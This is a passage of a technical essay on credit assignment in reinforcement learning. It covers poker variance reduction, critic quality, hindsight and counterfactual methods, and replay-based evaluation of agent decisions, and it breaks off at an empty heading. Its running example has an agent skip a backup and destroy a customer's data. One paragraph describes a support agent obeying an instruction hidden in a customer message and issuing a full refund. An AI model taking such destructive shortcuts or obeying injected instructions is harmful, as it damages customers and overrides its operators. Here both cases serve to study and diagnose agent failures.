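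AIVAT makes two further adjustments when the tester knows one player's strategy. It treats that player's randomised choices as chance events and corrects for them too. It also averages over all the private cards the player might have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way. The first adjustment differs from *Skill or Luck?*, which counts the effect of a sampled action as skill because the purpose of training is to learn which actions to make more likely. A tester wants to measure the average strength of a fixed strategy, and the randomness in the player's choices only adds noise to that measurement.

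In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand from 25.96 chips to 8.10, so a test needs about a tenth as many hands. An earlier method that corrected only for the cards reduced it by 18%. The reduction depends heavily on how well u fits the players. In a toy version of poker, knowing one player's strategy removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players used the strategy behind u, but between 48% and 75% when one player called and raised at random.

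AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85% when it used the better value function of the poker program in *DeepStack* (2017). Over 44,852 games against 33 professionals, DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per game, and the corrected figure was 486, so luck barely affected the total. Sometimes the correction reverses the result. Pluribus, a later program, lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 88. AIVAT's corrected estimate was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25 (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*).

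The same has happened with language models. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had 14 of them play 5,000 hands each against a superhuman poker program:

| Model | Raw result (big blinds per 100 hands) | Luck-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |

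GPT-5.4 won chips from the program by a margin that would be large even for a strong professional, while GPT-5.3 lost heavily. After the correction for luck, both were losing players of about the same strength. For GPT-5.4, averaging over the hands the program could have held lowered the result from +29.1 to +5.5. Correcting for lucky cards took off another 9.6, and correcting for lucky choices by the program took off 13.8. A reward based on chips would therefore have reinforced GPT-5.4's losing play over 5,000 hands.

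### When the value estimates are wrong

The poker correction depends on the tester knowing the odds and on fixing the value function before anyone sees the hands. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke the second condition by fitting the value function u to the same Pluribus hands they were evaluating. One fitted function made every player appear to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other functions, they could make each player appear to have won or to have lost, at overwhelming levels of statistical significance. A poor value function can also increase the standard error, even if it is trained on separate hands. One trained on only 1,000 hands at a time raised it from 88 to 99. Giving less weight to hands where this function's estimates were more uncertain lowered the error to 75, at some risk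 of bias.

An agent's developers usually can't meet the first condition either. Suppose a tester rates both outcomes of the migration correctly but wrongly believes that only five in a thousand fail. Every run without a backup then gets a corrected score of 0.945, including the run that destroyed the data. The correction removes the noise but wrongly favors skipping the backup, because 0.945 is higher than the 0.9 for backing up.

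In training, the estimates come from a critic, the second model that PPO uses to predict values. Evidence suggests that critics for language models are often poor. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compared critics' predictions with values measured by sampling many continuations from the same point. The measured values changed sharply over a response, while the predictions stayed comparatively flat. If a critic's estimate doesn't fall when the agent skips the backup, the skill term is zero and the harm from that decision ends up in the luck term. Training the critic on only three well-separated points per response made its predictions less flat and improved the resulting policies.

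Other work points to different causes. *ProAct* (2026) attributes the problem to a shortage of samples in long tasks, which makes a critic's estimates vary widely. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that some value functions are too complex for a critic that must produce a single number in one pass. If so, more data wouldn't be enough.

Even a good critic has trouble estimating the risk of rare disasters. Suppose the agent has skipped the backup 20 times without a failure, which happens 36% of the time. The critic will value skipping at about 1.0. For an agent that skips half the time, the starting value becomes 0.95 and the advantage of skipping becomes +0.05. If a migration then fails, the return splits into 0.95 + 0.05 − 11.0 = −10. The sum is correct, but it would be correct for any estimates, because the intermediate values cancel. The split attributes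 the whole loss to bad luck, so an update based on the skill term alone would make the agent more likely to skip the backup, even when the update comes from the run that lost the data.

The error can be detected, since the luck terms after skipping now average −0.55 instead of zero. One failure could also be enough to correct it. A critic that gave all 21 skips equal weight would lower its estimate for skipping to 0.48, well below the 0.9 for backing up. But detecting or correcting the error requires a failure during training. If failures are too rare for that, the critic will keep counting the skipped backup as skill.

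## Credit from hindsight and from counterfactuals

A critic has to estimate an action's value without knowing what will follow, so it can easily miss a rare disaster. The training program updates the agent after the episode ends, when the record includes everything that followed. Several methods use these later events to judge earlier actions. But the later events partly result from the action itself, and a method that mishandles this can teach the agent nothing, or the wrong thing.

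### How likely the action looks afterwards

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare the policy π(a | s) with a hindsight probability h(a | s, y), the probability that the agent took action a in situation s, given that the episode later reached situation y. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s).

The ratio is above 1 if the action made y more likely, below 1 if it made y less likely, and exactly 1 if it made no difference. The method (HCA) uses it to weight each later reward:

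A(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄(s) + E[Σₖ (h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s) − 1) γᵏrₖ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, r̄(s) is its average over the policy's actions, and the sum runs over the later steps. If the action had no influence on reaching a situation, HCA multiplies the reward there by zero, which removes luck unrelated to the action.

In the migration, making a backup gives an immediate reward of −0.1, and the final reward is 1.0 if the data survive and −10 if they don't. The agent skips the backup half the time. If the data survive, the probability that it skipped is 48.7%, so the ratio for skipping is 0.974. If the data are lost, it certainly skipped, so the ratio is 2. Skipping then gets a credit of +0.02 from every run in which the data survive and −9.95 from every run in which they don't. These credits average −0.225, which is the true advantage of skipping. The formula averages over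 all runs, including those in which the agent made a backup.

With the ordinary baseline, a clean migration without a backup gets undeserved credit because its return is 0.325 above average. HCA removes most of that credit, but the standard deviation of the push on θ falls only from 0.85 to 0.78, even with exact hindsight probabilities. Nearly all the noise comes from the rare losses, and HCA keeps them as relevant because only an agent that skipped the backup can suffer them.

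A second version of HCA uses the return instead of later situations:

A(s, a) = E[(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G)) G | s, a]

This is simpler to learn because the return is a single number. But the formula is valid only if every action could have produced every possible return, and in the migration only a backup earns 0.9. The action can therefore be inferred from the return, so h is always 1 for the action the agent took, and the formula fails. It makes the agent skip more often if it skips less than a third of the time, and less often if it skips more than that, so the agent would end up skipping one backup in three.

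Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small artificial tasks. In one, the first choice determines the final reward, but the rewards in between are pure noise. The version based on later situations handled this noise best. The version based on the return did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it also had to learn the noise. In another task, two actions usually lead to two different situations with overlapping rewards, so a worse action can easily look better by luck. Both versions beat the ordinary policy gradient when the agent could see which situation it had reached, but only the version based on the return beat it when the agent couldn't.

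### Later events in the baseline

Counterfactual credit assignment (CCA), the method that Mesnard and colleagues propose, adds a summary Φ of later events to the baseline, so that it can also remove luck that comes after the action. Leaving out discounting, the gradient becomes

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) (Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φₜ))],

where Gₜ is the return from step t onward and V(s, Φ) is the average return over episodes with the same situation and the same summary. In the soccer example, Φ would include Megan's ability. With so strong a teammate Alice's side was likely to win anyway, so the baseline is close to the actual result and her poor play gets almost no credit.

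CCA requires that, given the situation, Φ contain no information about the action, because a baseline that depends on the action can bias the gradient. Suppose Φ records whether a backup file exists. The baseline is then 0.9 for runs with a backup and 0.45 for runs without one. It includes the whole difference between the two choices, so G − V averages zero for both and the agent never learns to back up. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the result seems to depend entirely on chance. If Φ contains only some information about the action, the baseline includes part of the difference.

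Whether the data survived is a leak as well, since only an agent without a backup can lose them. Whether the migration broke partway is allowed, provided that migrations break equally often with and without a backup. With this as Φ, the values of G − V are:

| | Baseline | Skipped the backup | Made a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration worked | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Migration broke | −4.55 | −5.45 | +5.45 |

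The average push is still −0.1125, but its standard deviation is 0.60, so the agent needs about half as many attempts as with the ordinary baseline. This is partly because runs in which the migration broke and the agent had a backup now show how much the backup was worth. With the ordinary baseline, those runs count the same as any other run with a backup.

A designer who knows which events the agent can't influence can choose Φ by hand. Otherwise CCA has to learn it. One network computes Φ from the whole episode, and a second uses Φ to predict the return. A third predicts the action from the situation and Φ, and training penalises the first network if Φ changes the predicted probabilities of the actions.

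In a test where the agent had to match a number and received a noisy reward, more noise badly hurt an ordinary policy gradient but hardly affected CCA. Weakening the penalty made CCA much worse. CCA also lost some performance when there was almost no noise, because Φ still leaked a little information about the action, so the agent attributed effects of its own action to chance.

A harder test had three rooms. The agent could pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second, and, if it had the key, open a door in the third for a reward of 1. In each episode, the apples were either all worth 1 or all worth 10. For an agent that always collects the apples, an ordinary baseline gives taking the key (and opening the door) an advantage of 46 when each apple is worth 10 and −44 when each is worth 1. Leaving the key gets 45 and −45. The key therefore changes the advantage by only 1, while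 the value of the apples changes it by 90. Once Φ includes the apples' value, taking the key gets 1 and leaving it gets 0, whatever the apples are worth. CCA quickly learned to open the door, while the ordinary method needed about three billion steps to open it 80% of the time. Both versions of HCA did worse than CCA, even when the apples had a fixed value.

Mesnard and colleagues also show that HCA and CCA are special cases of one formula, which multiplies the baseline V(s, Φ) by π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ). HCA allows later events that reveal something about the action and corrects for them with this ratio, while CCA forces the ratio to be 1.

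COCOA (Meulemans and colleagues, 2023) returns to correcting with a ratio. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives COCOA's credit as P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1, where u is usually the later reward itself rather than the situation in which the agent received it. An action gets no credit for a reward that is equally likely whatever the agent does. In the migration, the final reward and the survival of the data coincide, so COCOA and HCA give the same numbers.

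### Changing an action while keeping the luck

Despite their names, these methods work with averages over real episodes. A counterfactual in the strict sense concerns one particular episode and what would have happened in it had the agent acted differently while chance stayed the same. Li and colleagues define this with a structural causal model, which has a function for every variable and puts all the randomness into separate noise variables u:

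sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

Rewards and the agent's own choices are determined by similar functions. Once the noise is fixed, nothing random remains. To find a counterfactual, one infers the noise from what happened, changes the action, and recomputes the rest of the episode with the same noise.

Changing one action at a time can assign too much credit or blame. Suppose the agent could also have tested the migration on a copy, and either the test or the backup would have saved the data. Ignoring any penalty for taking precautions, an agent that took neither scored −10 when it could have scored 1. Adding either one alone would have gained 11 points, so the two omissions together receive 22 points of blame for a loss of 11.

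Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, solve this. Let Z be a set of steps at which the simulation replaces the agent's actions, and let f(Z) = G − G_Z be the actual return minus the return with those replacements. In an episode of T steps, the credit for step t is

φₜ = Σ_Z [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)],

where the sum covers every set Z that doesn't include t. This is the average effect of replacing action t over all the orders in which one could replace the actions. The credits add up to the actual return minus the return with every action replaced. In the example, the two omissions get −5.5 each.

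The credit also depends on what replaces the actions. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid world where the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. When random actions replaced the agent's own, all 13 steps got similar credit. When the replacements came from a program that walks towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because the program would have taken them anyway. During training, the replacements come from the agent's current policy.

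The training method, φ-PPO, runs PPO with φₜ in place of the reward at each step. Li and colleagues prove that the average gradient stays the same, so the credits can change how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best. Computing the credits exactly would require simulating every possible set of replacements, so the program samples a few sets, or just one, per episode.

Li and colleagues hold chance only partly fixed. The program reuses the recorded result as long as the simulated episode has the same situation and action as the real one, and draws new noise where they differ.

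### The SkillLuck test

SkillLuck is a task with 100 steps and two actions to choose from at each. The first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip at the second step decides the reward, whatever the agent does later. An agent that knows the right last action gets about twice as much reward on the skill branch as on the luck branch. A run counted as a success if, for 200 episodes in a row, the agent chose the best action with a probability above 0.9 wherever its choice mattered.

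Li and colleagues compared φ-PPO with ten other methods, including PPO, both versions of HCA, CCA and COCOA, using 50 runs per setting. Without extra noise, several of these methods matched or beat φ-PPO. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, φ-PPO beat all of them, and PPO and the plain policy gradient both failed. Over 100 steps, this noise gives the return a standard deviation of about 29, while the two branches differ by less than half a point. φ-PPO can cancel much of the noise. For example, when the simulation replaces only the last action, the noise from earlier steps is the same in both versions of the episode and disappears from the difference.

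HCA failed even without noise because both branches end with the same observation, so the final situation doesn't show which branch the agent chose. Agents trained with methods that were slow to pass credit back over 100 steps learned to take the luck branch, where the reward comes early. Li and colleagues criticise the hindsight methods more generally for judging each action in isolation, when the value of choosing the skill branch depends on what the agent does at the end of it. They argue that another group in the comparison, methods that train a sequence model to predict the return, mixes the agent's influence with the environment's randomness.

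In a simplified version of the task with a randomly acting agent, Li and colleagues report that only their method gives the first action more credit on a successful skill run than on a luck run. This is true on average over the coin flip. But in a single luck run that pays 1, the first action gets a credit of 0.25, compared with 0.125 in a successful skill run. In a luck run that pays nothing, it gets −0.25. The last action on the luck branch correctly gets zero, but the first action, choosing to gamble, still gets credit for winning.

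The evidence for φ-PPO comes from tasks small enough for a table to list every situation. On a second task, which required up to 25 correct actions in a row, φ-PPO was the only method that still worked beyond 10 to 15 steps, but it needed 16 simulated episodes for each real one and used more simulation in total than it saved. On SkillLuck it needed one simulated episode per real one and at most a quarter as many episodes. φ-PPO requires a simulator that can return to an earlier situation. Li and colleagues leave tests on Atari games to future work.

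### One migration with chance held fixed

Suppose the agent skipped the backup and the migration worked. With a backup and the same luck, it would have scored 0.9 instead of 1.0, so skipping was better by 0.1. If the migration broke, the agent scored −10 instead of the 0.9 it would have earned with a backup, so skipping was worse by 10.9. Both comparisons are correct, but only their average, weighted by probability, shows that skipping was a bad decision. That average is the difference in expected return between the two choices, 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 10.9 = −0.45.

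So in 95% of cases, a perfectly accurate counterfactual about a single run favours the reckless choice. It compares the action with the best action given how the migration turned out, which the agent couldn't know in advance, so it doesn't measure decision quality.

φ-PPO gives the same kind of credit. The migration has only one decision, and half the replacements repeat the agent's choice, so a lucky skip gets +0.05 and an unlucky one −5.45. As with CCA, training on many runs still leads to the right policy, and with less noise if the credits are accurate. With many simulated replacements per run, the standard deviation of the push would fall from 0.85 to 0.42. With a single replacement, as in the SkillLuck test, it would stay at about 0.85, because the replacement brings in as much luck of its own as the comparison removes. And if no migration breaks during training, in reality or in simulation,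 every skipped backup gets positive credit or none.

### What records can't show

A backup always earns 0.9, so it is easy to work out what an agent that skipped it would have scored with one. Other counterfactuals are much harder. Suppose the agent can choose between two migration tools, each of which fails 5% of the time. It uses the first, which fails. Whether the second would have worked depends on why the tools fail. If failures come from damage in the database, the second would have failed too, and the choice of tool made no difference. If each tool fails independently at random, the second would probably have worked, and the choice lost the customer's data. The records look the same in both cases, because each database goes through only one migration. More records would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether the second tool would have worked.

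Mesnard and colleagues illustrate the problem with computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a bet on a fair coin. In one model, the player wins by guessing correctly. In the other, the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. Both guesses win half the time in either model, but a different guess would always have changed the result in the first model and never in the second. Nobody can tell the models apart from recorded bets, however many there are, so anyone who wants the counterfactual has to assume how chance affects the result.

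Li and colleagues assume that the noise is independent for every combination of situation and action. In the example with two tools, their simulation would give the second tool a fresh 95% chance of success even if the database was damaged. They point out that one can describe any environment of the kind they study this way without changing which policy is best. The assumption is therefore harmless for finding the best policy, but it may be false for a particular run.

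Mesnard and colleagues similarly argue that a wrong counterfactual doesn't lead to a wrong policy, though it can slow learning, because all models that fit the data agree on the average effect of an action. In one of their examples, a drug cures two thirds of patients, while one third recover without it. If the drug never harms anyone, the counterfactual estimates of its effect have a variance of 1/6. If it cures two thirds of patients but prevents the remaining third from recovering, the variance is 1, though the recorded cure rates are the same. They suggest choosing the model with the lowest variance, even if it isn't the true one. This is reasonable for training, but a developer who wants to know whether the agent's choice of tool destroyed a customer's data needs the true model.

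CCA partly avoids the problem by using less information. It estimates the average return of another action over all episodes with the same Φ. Mesnard and colleagues prove that records are enough to estimate this average if Φ is independent of the action and a further technical assumption holds. But we can't tell from that average what would have happened in this particular episode.

### Hindsight credit for language-model agents

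HCA needs the probability of each action given the outcome. The original method trains a separate model to estimate it, which is hard when an action can be any piece of text. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own language model instead. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, as in GRPO.
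2. The program adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures how probable each recorded action now is, averaged over its words.
3. It divides this score by the average score of all the actions in the same attempt, and limits how large or small the resulting ratio ρ can be.
4. It multiplies ρ by the attempt's return, rescales the result across the group, and adds it to the GRPO advantage with a fixed weight.

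The model only has to score text that already exists, so the extra work takes about 8% of training time.

HCAPO raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4%. On WebShop, the rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8%. An optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring actions raised the ALFWorld rate to 96.9%. The agent also took fewer steps per WebShop task, about 5.8 compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

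Hindsight may not be the main reason for HCAPO's large gain over GRPO. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares what happened after different attempts reached the same situation, scored 90.8% and 72.8% without hindsight. The differences between HCAPO and GiGPO are smaller than the variation between runs, and Tan and colleagues took GiGPO's results from its original paper. *GraphHCA* (2026) criticises GiGPO and similar methods for never considering how likely an action was given the actual outcome. It proposes a closed formula for hindsight credit that would replace HCAPO's extra pass through the model.

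HCAPO's ratio also differs from HCA's. Harutyunyan and colleagues divide by the action's probability before the outcome is known, while Tan and colleagues divide by the average score of the other actions in the attempt, which they consider a workable substitute. An action could therefore score well because its wording is easy to predict, whether or not it contributed to the success. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may give imprecise scores, and that a prompt containing the outcome is unlike the prompts the agent normally receives.

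HCAPO's treatment of successful attempts is a problem for the migration. Tan and colleagues set negative hindsight signals in these attempts to zero so that hindsight can't reduce the credit GRPO gives. If an agent skips the backup and the migration works, HCAPO can increase the credit for skipping but can't reduce it. Making a backup could get less credit, because HCAPO gives less to steps that look redundant, and copying data without ever using the copy may look redundant once the prompt reveals that the migration succeeded. Neither ALFWorld nor WebShop tests for this, but developers can change an action and rerun the rest of the episode to check whether such scores identify the actions that mattered.

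## Re-running an episode from a decision point

A record shows what followed the action the agent took, but what would have followed another action is partly guesswork. If the task runs on software that can be reset, developers can simply try the other action. To evaluate one decision by replay, a tester

1. restores the situation just before the decision, including the files, the databases and the agent's conversation so far,
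2. executes the original action and lets the same policy finish the task,
3. restores the situation again, executes an alternative, and lets the policy finish, and
4. repeats both branches many times and compares their average returns, or their success rates if the task is pass-or-fail.

Each average estimates Q for one action, without a critic or a hindsight model. Sometimes the tester has to pick the alternative action, because a coding agent may produce the same next action every time it restarts from a given point (*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, 2026). For example, if an agent always skips the backup, restarting it repeatedly won't show the value of making one.

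Snapshots can also omit information that affects how a run continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 states of a simulated task in which tools fail at random, and continued each with a fixed script. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Different calls failed because the snapshot didn't record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference. This precision is necessary for reproducing a particular run, but comparing averages only requires that tools fail at the right rate.

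### Why the original action has to run again

Re-running the original action is useful even when the record shows how it turned out, because the recorded result is a single draw and people usually investigate runs because they went badly. Suppose an agent skipped the backup, started the migration and lost the data. A tester returns to the moment before the migration command, rewords the command without changing what it does, and finds that the migration now works in 95% of replays. The new wording seems to fix the problem when compared with the recorded loss, but the old wording would also have worked in 95% of replays.

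In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how large this effect can be. Their benchmark gives a model the record of a failed run in a simulated back office and asks for one replacement action that would rescue it. They kept only failures that the agent repeated on most fresh attempts. Even so, when they replayed the agent's own action at a random step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. They therefore replay the original action five times at the same step as the replacement and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. They call this control a placebo. In one run, a model proposed a different refund amount, and none of the five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the original action. Comparing the proposal only with the recorded failure would have hidden this difference.

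### Giving both branches the same luck

A tester can reduce the noise by using the same random numbers in both branches, a technique called common random numbers. Suppose one migration tool fails on 5% of databases, and another fails on those plus a further 1% of all databases. The second tool scores 0.11 points worse on average. If each branch draws its own random numbers, the tester needs about 9,400 pairs of replays for this gap to be three standard errors from zero. If both tools run on the same database in each pair, about 900 pairs are enough, because the failures they share cancel out.

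Sharing luck between the branches doesn't help with the backup decision. An agent with a backup scores 0.9 whether or not the migration breaks, so its score has no variation to cancel the noise in the branch without a backup.

Reusing the same random numbers also works less well for language models. Once two branches contain different text, the model assigns different probabilities to the next word, so the same random number can select different words. Mahale (2026) calculates how often the branches can still select the same word in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. If 18% of the probability would have to move to make the two distributions equal, the best possible scheme selects the same word 82% of the time. In a simulation with 32 words, reusing the random number did so only 41% of the time.

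### Replay as a training signal

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes an early version of this method, called "vine", for training simulated robots and game players. The program picks situations from ordinary attempts, tries several actions in each, and runs each branch with the same random numbers. This estimates advantages much more precisely than single attempts do, but it takes many more simulator runs and works only if the system can return to any earlier state.

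A language model solving a maths problem meets that condition easily. The situation is just the text so far, so the program can feed it back to the model and ask for another continuation. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to replace PPO's critic. Before each reasoning step, the program samples K continuations, nine by default, and averages their returns:

V̂(sₜ) = (1/K) Σₖ R(ηₖ)

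Here R(ηₖ) is the return of continuation ηₖ. The advantage of a step is rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ). The continuations aren't used to update the policy.

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the estimates against averages over 256 continuations. For most of training, PPO's critic was barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, while VinePPO usually picked correctly. Each round of training took up to twice as long with VinePPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. Accuracy rose as K went from 1 to 3 to 9. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cautions that feeding text back in may not exactly reproduce the model's original internal state, and recommends reporting how much identical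 replays differ.

VinePPO's formula has no luck term, and for maths it doesn't need one, because the next situation is always the old text plus the new step. When an agent uses tools, the advantage it gets depends on when the program measures the value. The agent that skips the backup half the time starts from a value of 0.675. If the program measures again after the agent decides to skip but before the migration runs, the value is 0.45, and skipping gets its true advantage of −0.225. If the program waits until the migration has worked, the value is 1.0 and skipping gets +0.325, the same undeserved credit as with an ordinary baseline. Even if the program measures before the migration, the migration would succeed in all nine continuations 63% of the time, and the program would then estimate the value at 1.0 instead of 0.45.

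*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies replay to a software agent. At up to four steps per attempt, the program restores the code, samples a different action and runs one continuation. It gives priority to steps where the agent was uncertain and the action changed files. The advantage of the original action is the recorded return minus the return of the continuation. The agent solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for an agent trained with GRPO for the same amount of time. For the same number of ordinary attempts, replay increased computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours.

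One such pair of results is very weak evidence about one action, but training averages over thousands of pairs. Using the recorded return is also reasonable here, because the program doesn't select for failed attempts. The training tasks had passed a three-rerun filter meant to keep only deterministic tasks, so the gain may not carry over to tasks where the environment adds much luck.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

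*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses replay for diagnosis instead of training. In the main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and a support agent obeys it. The agent decides to issue the refund one step before actually issuing it, so the earlier step is the one to fix.

The program's basic test holds the earlier steps fixed, lets the same policy choose again at one step, runs the episode to the end several times, and compares the share of bad endings with the outcome of the recorded run. The program can also intervene more strongly by forcing a different action, replacing a tool's output, editing the conversation or switching to another model.

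Choosing again at an early step also re-runs every later step, so an irrelevant step can appear to matter. Mahale demonstrates this with an artificial chain of four steps. The second step retrieves a 0 or a 1 at random. The fourth copies that value with probability 0.9 and otherwise outputs the other value. The score is the average of these two steps' values, and the first and third steps do nothing. In a run that scored 1, choosing again at the first step lowers the score by 0.5 on average, the same amount as choosing again at the decisive second step.

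Shah deals with this by blaming the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. In 60 runs of the artificial chain, Mahale found that this rule always identified the fourth step, while keeping the later luck as it was in the recorded run identified the second step in 52. Both answers are defensible, because the first method finds where the result became inevitable and the second finds the choice that made the difference. Keeping the luck fixed fails in about a tenth of runs, where the fourth step reverses the second and their effects cancel, so the decisive step appears to have done nothing.

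Running the original action again would also remove the false effect, because the average score is 0.5 whether the agent repeats the useless first step or changes it. Without that control, the rule would misleadingly attribute the lost database to the migration command instead of the missing backup, since issuing the command again usually works.

For failures that require two mistakes together, Shah computes Shapley values, as φ-PPO does. In an artificial test, the two responsible steps got 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step got about zero. The total was close to the correct 0.91. All the validation used artificial models with known causes. The agent demonstrations used mocked tools, and the method doesn't cover real tools with side effects.

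### Testing replay against itself

In a real task nobody knows how much each step contributed, so researchers use replay to check credit scores that take less compute. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) tested whether replay is consistent enough for this. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model working in ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks on which HCAPO did well.

Zhang took four decisions from each of 43 recorded episodes, 172 in all. At each decision, the program ran the original action and four alternatives, continuing the episode 16 times after each action. It then repeated the whole process with new random seeds, producing two independent banks with 27,520 continuations in total. The measured effect of a decision is the success rate of the original action minus the average success rate of the four alternatives. If replay is reliable, the two banks should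 agree on these effects.

The table compares effects from the first bank, using some or all of its continuations, with effects from the full second bank. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of effects follow a straight line when plotted against each other, and the rank correlation measures how well the two banks agree on the order of the effects.

| Continuations per action | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Average difference in effect |
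|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

With more continuations, the two banks agreed much better on the sizes of the effects but barely better on their order. This is probably because a few decisions had large effects that showed up in both banks, while most had effects near zero, so their order was mostly noise. The rank correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.134 to 0.517. The banks agreed more on order within single episodes, where 103 of 150 pairs of decisions had the same order in both, excluding 108 pairs that tied in at least one bank.

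Only 3 of the 172 effects were individually distinguishable from zero. The typical interval was 0.589 wide, so a decision could have looked neutral and still changed the chance of success by 25 percentage points in either direction. Zhang's intervals are conservative because each allows for error in five success rates at once.

The audit then tested whether credit scores help to rescue failed episodes. For each of 30 failures, a score picked one of the four decisions to change. The first bank's results picked the best alternative there, and the second bank measured how well it worked. One score was the agent's own confidence in its action, one was adapted from HCAPO, and one came from an AI judge. The gains are in percentage points, with adjusted intervals in brackets:

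| Decision picked by | Compared with re-running the original action | Compared with changing a random decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's confidence | +8.54 (0.6 to 20.6) | +3.33 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| HCAPO-style score | +8.54 (0.6 to 20.6) | +3.33 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| AI judge | +5.00 (−0.2 to 13.5) | +3.54 (0.0 to 9.0) |
| Random choice | +3.13 (−1.7 to 11.7) | |

The gain of 8.54 points is good evidence that changing an action can rescue a failed episode. It is weaker evidence that the scores pick the right decision to change, because replay chose the new action, and the same procedure may work nearly as well at a random decision. The first two rows also aren't independent evidence, since their scores picked the same decision in 23 of the 30 failures. Removing the outcome from the HCAPO-style score left the average gain unchanged.

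The results don't show that step-level scores are useless. The data are compatible with an advantage of 13 points over random choice, and the audit covers only one small model, one environment and 30 failures. In a separate comparison with few replays, the judge's scores had a weak but statistically detectable correlation with the measured effects, 0.114 in the median episode. Scores can also be useful for training even if they rank steps badly. Zhang notes that adding a baseline that depends on the history can change the order of the scores without changing the average gradient. A short training test was inconclusive. Scores that used hindsight were 1.56 points ahead after three updates and 1.56 points behind after six, and only 7 of 96 groups of attempts had any variation in reward to learn from.

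### What a reliable answer costs

If returns have standard deviation σ and the two actions differ by Δ on average, the number of replays needed to put the difference z standard errors from zero is

n = (zσ / Δ)².

This version of the formula applies when only one of the two actions has a random return. Backing up always earns 0.9, so one replay is enough to measure its value. Returns from skipping have a standard deviation of 2.4, and the gap between the two actions' average returns is 0.45. For that gap to equal three standard errors, skipping must be replayed (3 × 2.4 / 0.45)², or about 255, times. With the 16 replays used in Zhang's audit, there is a 44% chance that no migration fails and skipping looks better by 0.1.

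The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested used about 430,000 tokens per attempt. At that rate, judging one decision with 255 full-length replays would take around 109 million tokens, although replays that start late in an episode would use fewer. Rarer disasters require more replays. If one migration in a thousand fails and the penalty for failure is 1,000 points, the tester needs about 11,000 replays.

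Pass-or-fail tasks have no extreme losses, but the outcomes of both actions are usually random, and the difference between their success rates is often small. A tester needs about 450 replays of each action to detect a gap of ten percentage points between two actions that succeed about half the time.

A tester who knows the odds needs far fewer replays if they make failures common and reduce the penalty for each one, as in the training example where half the migrations fail. The standard deviation then drops to 0.55, and about 14 replays are enough. A test doesn't update the agent, so it can't teach the agent the wrong odds, but the agent mustn't be able to tell that failures have become more frequent.

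### Luck that was settled before the decision

Replay averages only over chance events that come after the restored point. Suppose a damaged index, present in 5% of databases, causes every failed migration. Restoring the database also restores any damage, so all 255 replays end the same way. If this customer's database is sound, skipping the backup earns 1.0 every time, and the tester concludes with great confidence that it was the right choice.

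That conclusion is correct for this database but wrong as a judgment of the decision, because the agent couldn't know that the index was sound. To measure decision quality, the tester has to vary the hidden facts too, for example by replaying the same choice on many databases that look identical to the agent. Similarly, if a simulated customer has an unspoken preference, the tester has to replay the conversation with customers who want different things but have said the same words so far.

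### When nobody can run the episode again

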